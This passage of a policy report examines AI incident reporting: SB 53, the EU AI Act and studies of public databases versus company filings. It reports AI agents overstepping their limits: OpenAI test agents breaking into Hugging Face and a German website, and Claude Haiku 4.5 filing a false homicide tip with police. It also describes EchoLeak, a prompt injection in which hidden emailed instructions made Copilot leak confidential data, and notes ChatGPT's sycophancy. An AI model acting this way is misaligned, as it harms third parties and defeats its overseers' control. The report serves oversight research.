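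The public channel wouldn't have made up for the lack of a required report from OpenAI. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it didn't know that the agents came from OpenAI's internal testing, so it couldn't have completed the fourth item on the form. The threshold that spared OpenAI from having to report also applied to Hugging Face. The break-in would easily qualify as an incident under the working definition in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which covers any event that caused or could have caused real-world harm.

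Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. State Senator Scott Wiener, the law's sponsor, told KQED in July that the law was still strong, though unfinished. In September he told Mission Local that an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. That bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down.

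OpenAI, which once opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. According to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026), the company wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It would define these as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That definition closely fits the Hugging Face break-in but might miss other failures. For example, Mission Local mentions a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May. The definition would cover such a case only if the agents' conduct could also have exposed confidential information.

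GovAI proposes broader mandatory reporting that includes near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends rules on which data developers must preserve, more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its source, and follow-up to ensure that companies fix failures and share the lessons. Better tracing could have helped Hugging Face identify its attacker sooner.

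GovAI also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious events, and the limits on METR's inquiry help explain why. OpenAI restricted the inquiry to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had detected irregular behaviour in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. GovAI credits independent researchers and breached companies, among others, with bringing recent incidents to light. Yet it makes seven recommendations about developers and investigators without recommending a stronger public channel.

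### California's plans to expand reporting

In *Executive Order N-9-26*, signed on 18 September 2026, Governor Newsom asked a state agency to assess several changes to California's AI safety laws. One would require companies to report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently disclosed. The resulting recommendations, released on 18 November, would expand incident reporting, require independent safety testing and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They still need legislation. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

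Neither the order nor the November announcement proposes a larger role for the public, and the order refers only to what companies must report. The public might still benefit indirectly, because SB 53 uses the same definition of an incident for everyone. If legislators add loss-of-control incidents to that definition, a company in Hugging Face's position could report one through the public form. A wrongful arrest would still fall outside the definition. Cal OES could also still ignore public reports unless legislators changed "may review" to "shall review".

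### Who may report elsewhere

New York's RAISE Act, which also has a public channel, gives developers 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days under SB 53. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law that covers incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three states.

The EU's AI Act separates incident reports from complaints. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually its developer, must report serious incidents to a national market surveillance authority, normally within 15 days. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. A wrongful arrest based on facial recognition could therefore be an incident that the provider must report. The arrested person could complain to the authority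 under Article 85, which is open to anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act. A complaint requires an alleged violation as well as a harm, but the authority must take complaints into account in its work, whereas Cal OES may disregard a public report.

Article 55 of the AI Act puts a separate reporting duty on providers of the most powerful general-purpose models. GovAI notes that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face break-in, but the EU rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons between developers.

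The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, and Newsom's office describes the federal approach as mostly voluntary. A future federal rule could still displace part of California's system. SB 53 allows Cal OES to designate federal reporting standards that are substantially equivalent to or stricter than the state's, and developers may then follow those instead, even if they don't require reports to California. Cal OES could then still run its portal for the public while developers reported to the federal government.

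## What the evidence shows about public and developer reports

Supporters of public reporting expect companies to leave out incidents that outsiders already know about, while supporters of developer reporting expect outsiders to know too little to explain what went wrong. Studies of the public databases give some support to both views. The same records are weaker evidence of whether AI incidents are becoming more common or whether reporting them changes what companies do.

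### Incidents that company filings leave out

Because SB 53 reports are confidential, nobody outside government can yet compare them with the public databases. The nearest substitute is company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). These filings are public, and a company can be liable for misleading statements in them.

Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, started with 1,389 AIID incidents dated from 2019 to 2026. They could match 307 of these to 21 US-listed companies. For each matched incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the following 12 months, using rules fixed in advance.

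Only four of the 307 incidents (1.3%) were identifiable in the filings. In three more cases, the company mentioned a related lawsuit or investigation without clearly describing the incident. For 278 incidents, the filings contained only general language about the same kind of technology or harm, and this language matched both the technology and the harm in just 84 cases. For the other 22, the filings contained nothing relevant. As a check, the researchers read every relevant filing for 40 of the undisclosed incidents and found nothing that their searches had missed.

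The few incidents that companies disclosed had mostly cost them money or led to legal action. Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for closing a business that bought and sold homes with the help of an algorithm. General Motors reported a $478 million adjustment for restructuring Cruise, its self-driving car unit. Companies disclosed none of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content, and none of the 57 involving errors by generative AI. They disclosed two of the 42 most severe incidents, but the numbers are too small to show whether severity affects disclosure.

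Chincholikar and Chawla don't accuse any company of breaking the law, because leaving an incident out of a filing isn't necessarily a breach of duty. Companies have to disclose *material* information, which a reasonable investor would probably consider important. A wrongful arrest can be a disaster for the person arrested without affecting the software supplier's share price. During the period, no general US rule required companies to report AI incidents. Some companies may also have discussed an incident on their websites or in calls with investors, which the study didn't search.

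A second study, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), used a less strict test, which was whether a company had ever disclosed the type of risk involved, even if it never mentioned the incident. The study covered 9,001 incidents from the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. Language models labelled the incidents and the risks in the filings, and people checked samples of the labels. For 1,901 incidents, there were company filings from both before and after the incident. In half of these cases, the company disclosed that type of risk at neither point. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

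The gap depended heavily on who bore the harm. Filings covered the type of risk in 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but in only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to public information or democratic processes. For example, in November 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and the filings of Google's parent company, Alphabet, covered that type of risk. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, but Alphabet's filings before and after did not cover that type of risk.

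These results support keeping a public record that companies don't control. They are weaker evidence about safety laws like SB 53, which concern danger to people rather than to investors. Both studies also draw on the AIID, and neither can show how many incidents companies knew about but the press never found. Chincholikar and Chawla excluded another 243 incidents because the companies involved were private.

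Companies can also respond to a duty to disclose by writing more without giving more information. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to list cybersecurity risks whether or not they were particularly exposed. The lists then became less useful for predicting which companies would suffer a breach. Something similar may be happening with AI, since the share of S&P 500 companies naming it as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. A duty to report particular events, as in SB 53, is harder to satisfy with stock phrases.

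### What outsiders can and can't explain

The case for developer reports is stronger when the question is why an incident happened. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list what an investigator would need. The most important item is the activity log, which records the user's instructions, the web pages and other material the agent read, its written reasoning and its actions. An investigator also needs to know the exact version of the system, what the developer had recently changed, which tools the agent could use and what errors those tools produced. Sidhu and colleagues would add the organisation's internal records, such as which safeguards it had documented and how it approved decisions.

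A press article or a user's account rarely contains much of this. Ezell and colleagues point out that the AIID and the OECD monitor lack all the key items on their list. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) cites several critics, including Turri and Dzombak (2023), who say that media reports generally have too little technical detail to help developers avoid repeating a mistake.

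Reports from outsiders can get a flaw fixed without explaining why it occurred, as happened with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant. Outside researchers found that an attacker could email hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data, without the recipient doing anything. They told Microsoft, which fixed the flaw. But it isn't clear from the public notices why Copilot obeyed the email. It may have mistaken the hidden text for a request from the user, or recognised it as suspicious and complied anyway. Ezell and colleagues argue that to find out, and to judge whether the fix was adequate, investigators would need the logs, the model's reasoning and a record of changes to Copilot's defences.

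Users also have some evidence that developers lack. They know which accounts they connected to an agent, how they set up their browser and what software was on their computer. Even a short complaint can help a developer find evidence in its own records. When users report a problem to OpenAI, for example, they can include a conversation ID, which lets the company find the matching logs. Someone harmed by another person's use of AI has no conversation to identify.

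In July 2026, an AI model caused an incident that no outsider recognised. Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up tasks and carried them out on randomly selected web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, with a form for tips. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to create accounts, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but hadn't ruled out submitting forms. On 18 July, the model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page didn't include a description.

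Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October. According to Novaknown's blog post *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September. If that's right, the company took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to tell the police, who called the delay "unacceptable".

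A public reporting channel would hardly have helped. No user was involved, and a detective who opened the tip would probably have taken it for a vague message from a person. Only Anthropic's logs could show that a model had written it, and someone had to check them first. SB 53 wouldn't have required a report, since the tip injured nobody. Even a broader version of the law might not have shortened the delay by much, because its 15-day deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, and most of the delay came before that.

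Developers also lose their advantage if they delete the logs. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept users' inputs and the model's outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers opt out of storage. A person who takes two months to connect a harm to an AI system may report it after the logs have been deleted. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, such as when an agent makes financial decisions, although this would mean storing more private information.

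Even complete logs may not reveal what caused an incident. When ChatGPT became sycophantic in April 2025, OpenAI could say only that several changes that had each looked beneficial might have combined to cause it. A model's written reasoning also doesn't always accurately describe how it reached its answer.

### Why a rising count doesn't show rising danger

The number of recorded incidents depends on how readily people notice and report harm, how widely they use AI, and how often that use leads to harm. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* borrows from epidemiology to separate these factors. It calls the opportunity for harm *exposure* and estimates it separately from the harm itself.

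The paper's main example concerns people in the United States who turn to chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It counts a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. The database records and the estimates give very different pictures of the trend:

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID records | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
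| Matching OECD monitor records | 8 | 77 | Almost 10 times |
| OECD individual cases after cleaning | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations on the subject | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | About 1.7 times |
| Estimated share that were harmful | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

The estimates suggest that harmful conversations became more common because far more people were using chatbots, while the average conversation on the subject became safer. Someone who looked only at the records might conclude that chatbots had become six to ten times more dangerous. Of the 77 OECD records, only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and articles about general patterns.

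The estimates are rough because they rely largely on OpenAI's figures for how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning and how often its models respond well. They also assume that other chatbots are similar, though companion chatbots popular with teenagers may well be worse. After allowing for uncertainty, the researchers gave a 59% probability that use was rising while the harm rate fell, a 10% probability that the rate was getting worse, and the remaining 31% to no clear trend. They found the evidence on AI-assisted cyberattacks and deepfake scams too weak to classify.

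A small number of records doesn't show that a harm is rare. The paper gives the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where the press doesn't publish in English. Such a model could affect thousands of people without anyone ever reporting it. The records also can't be used to rank companies by safety. Alphabet accounts for 86 of the incidents in Chincholikar and Chawla's study and Tesla for 36, but Alphabet's products reach far more people, and the figures don't adjust for that.

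Comparing the same database over time is safer if its biases stay constant, because they then largely cancel out. That is a big assumption for a collection that depends on a small number of people. In the first half of 2026, the AIID had received 5,866 submissions, and 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of them. One editor's search of the Kosovo press created a visible cluster. Totals also depend on whether editors count a recurring failure as one incident or many.

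The records still provide a minimum count of a harm, as long as the cases are genuine and the AI's role in them is well established. They can also show that a type of harm exists before anyone has measured it. But to estimate a rate, researchers need to know how many people used the system, and usually only the developer or deployer has that figure. More public reports wouldn't supply it, and advertising a new reporting form could raise the number of reports even if nothing else changed. For harms that are widespread, or too private for people to report, the paper recommends surveys and data from the companies.

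### What happens after a report

If companies learned from public incident records, one might expect them to respond to those records. Richards and colleagues looked for such responses in 962 AIID incidents and 4,743 attached reports, downloaded in March 2025. The AIID's editors had tagged 163 of the reports, from 48 incidents, as responses. The researchers read them and found that only five were official, proactive statements from a developer or deployer. Many of the others recorded what victims, parents or lawmakers had done, or quoted a company spokesperson answering a journalist. None of the 163 seemed to have come directly from a company through the AIID's response process.

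The five official statements weren't very informative. After Microsoft's chatbot Tay began posting racist messages, for instance, the company published a blog post about learning from the episode and promised to improve, but the post, like the other four statements, didn't explain what would change. The count probably understates what companies did, since editors started tagging responses only in 2023 and a company can fix a fault without announcing it. Still, the results give little reason to hope that a public archive alone will persuade companies to share technical lessons, as airlines do.

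Responses seem to have depended more on who was harmed and who else got involved than on whether the responsible company was known. One organisation both developed and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents in the database, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. Among the incidents of this kind that drew a response, seven harmed users. Authorities held the company to account in three of the seven, in some cases under existing trade or data law, while the responses to most of the others were slight. Detroit police, who had wrongly arrested Robert Williams, changed how they used facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. These numbers are small and come from a press-based sample, but they suggest that publicity works best when a court or regulator can act on it.

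Publicity can also prompt lawmakers to act when nobody knows which company to blame. In 2023, students at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, reportedly circulated AI-generated nude images of female classmates. The police recovered no images, which made it hard to identify who was responsible. Parents organised meetings, and a 14-year-old student and her mother lobbied lawmakers in Washington. The state committed to drafting new laws, and two members of Congress reintroduced a bill against sharing such images. The AIID documented this campaign but did not cause it, so the case is stronger evidence for letting affected people speak publicly than for the value of a database entry.

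Outside evidence can also put pressure on developers. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study in which AI providers narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit published them. An audit gives a company a measured fault to correct, which a single complaint seldom does. Allmendinger and colleagues also cite a precedent for compulsory disclosure, in which injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings.

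The closest precedent for reports from the public is the UK's Yellow Card scheme, which collects suspected side effects of medicines from patients as well as health professionals. In a 2011 evaluation, Avery and colleagues found that patients described their reactions in more detail than professionals did, and more often explained how the reactions affected their lives. Combining the two groups' reports also produced more potential warning signs than using the professionals' reports alone. This is good evidence that people without technical training can contribute information that experts miss.

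AI differs from medicines in several ways that weaken the comparison. Patients usually know that they have taken a medicine, and its name is on the packet, but someone turned down for a job may not know that an algorithm was involved, let alone which one. A medicine also stays much the same from one packet to the next, while a developer can change a chatbot overnight. Many of the people harmed by AI never chose to use it. Richards and colleagues counted 39% of AIID incidents as harming members of the public going about activities they couldn't opt out of, such as walking down the street or dealing with a government office, compared with 35% that harmed users. The Yellow Card scheme also feeds into a regulator that can require new warnings or withdraw a medicine from sale, a power that AI incident databases lack.
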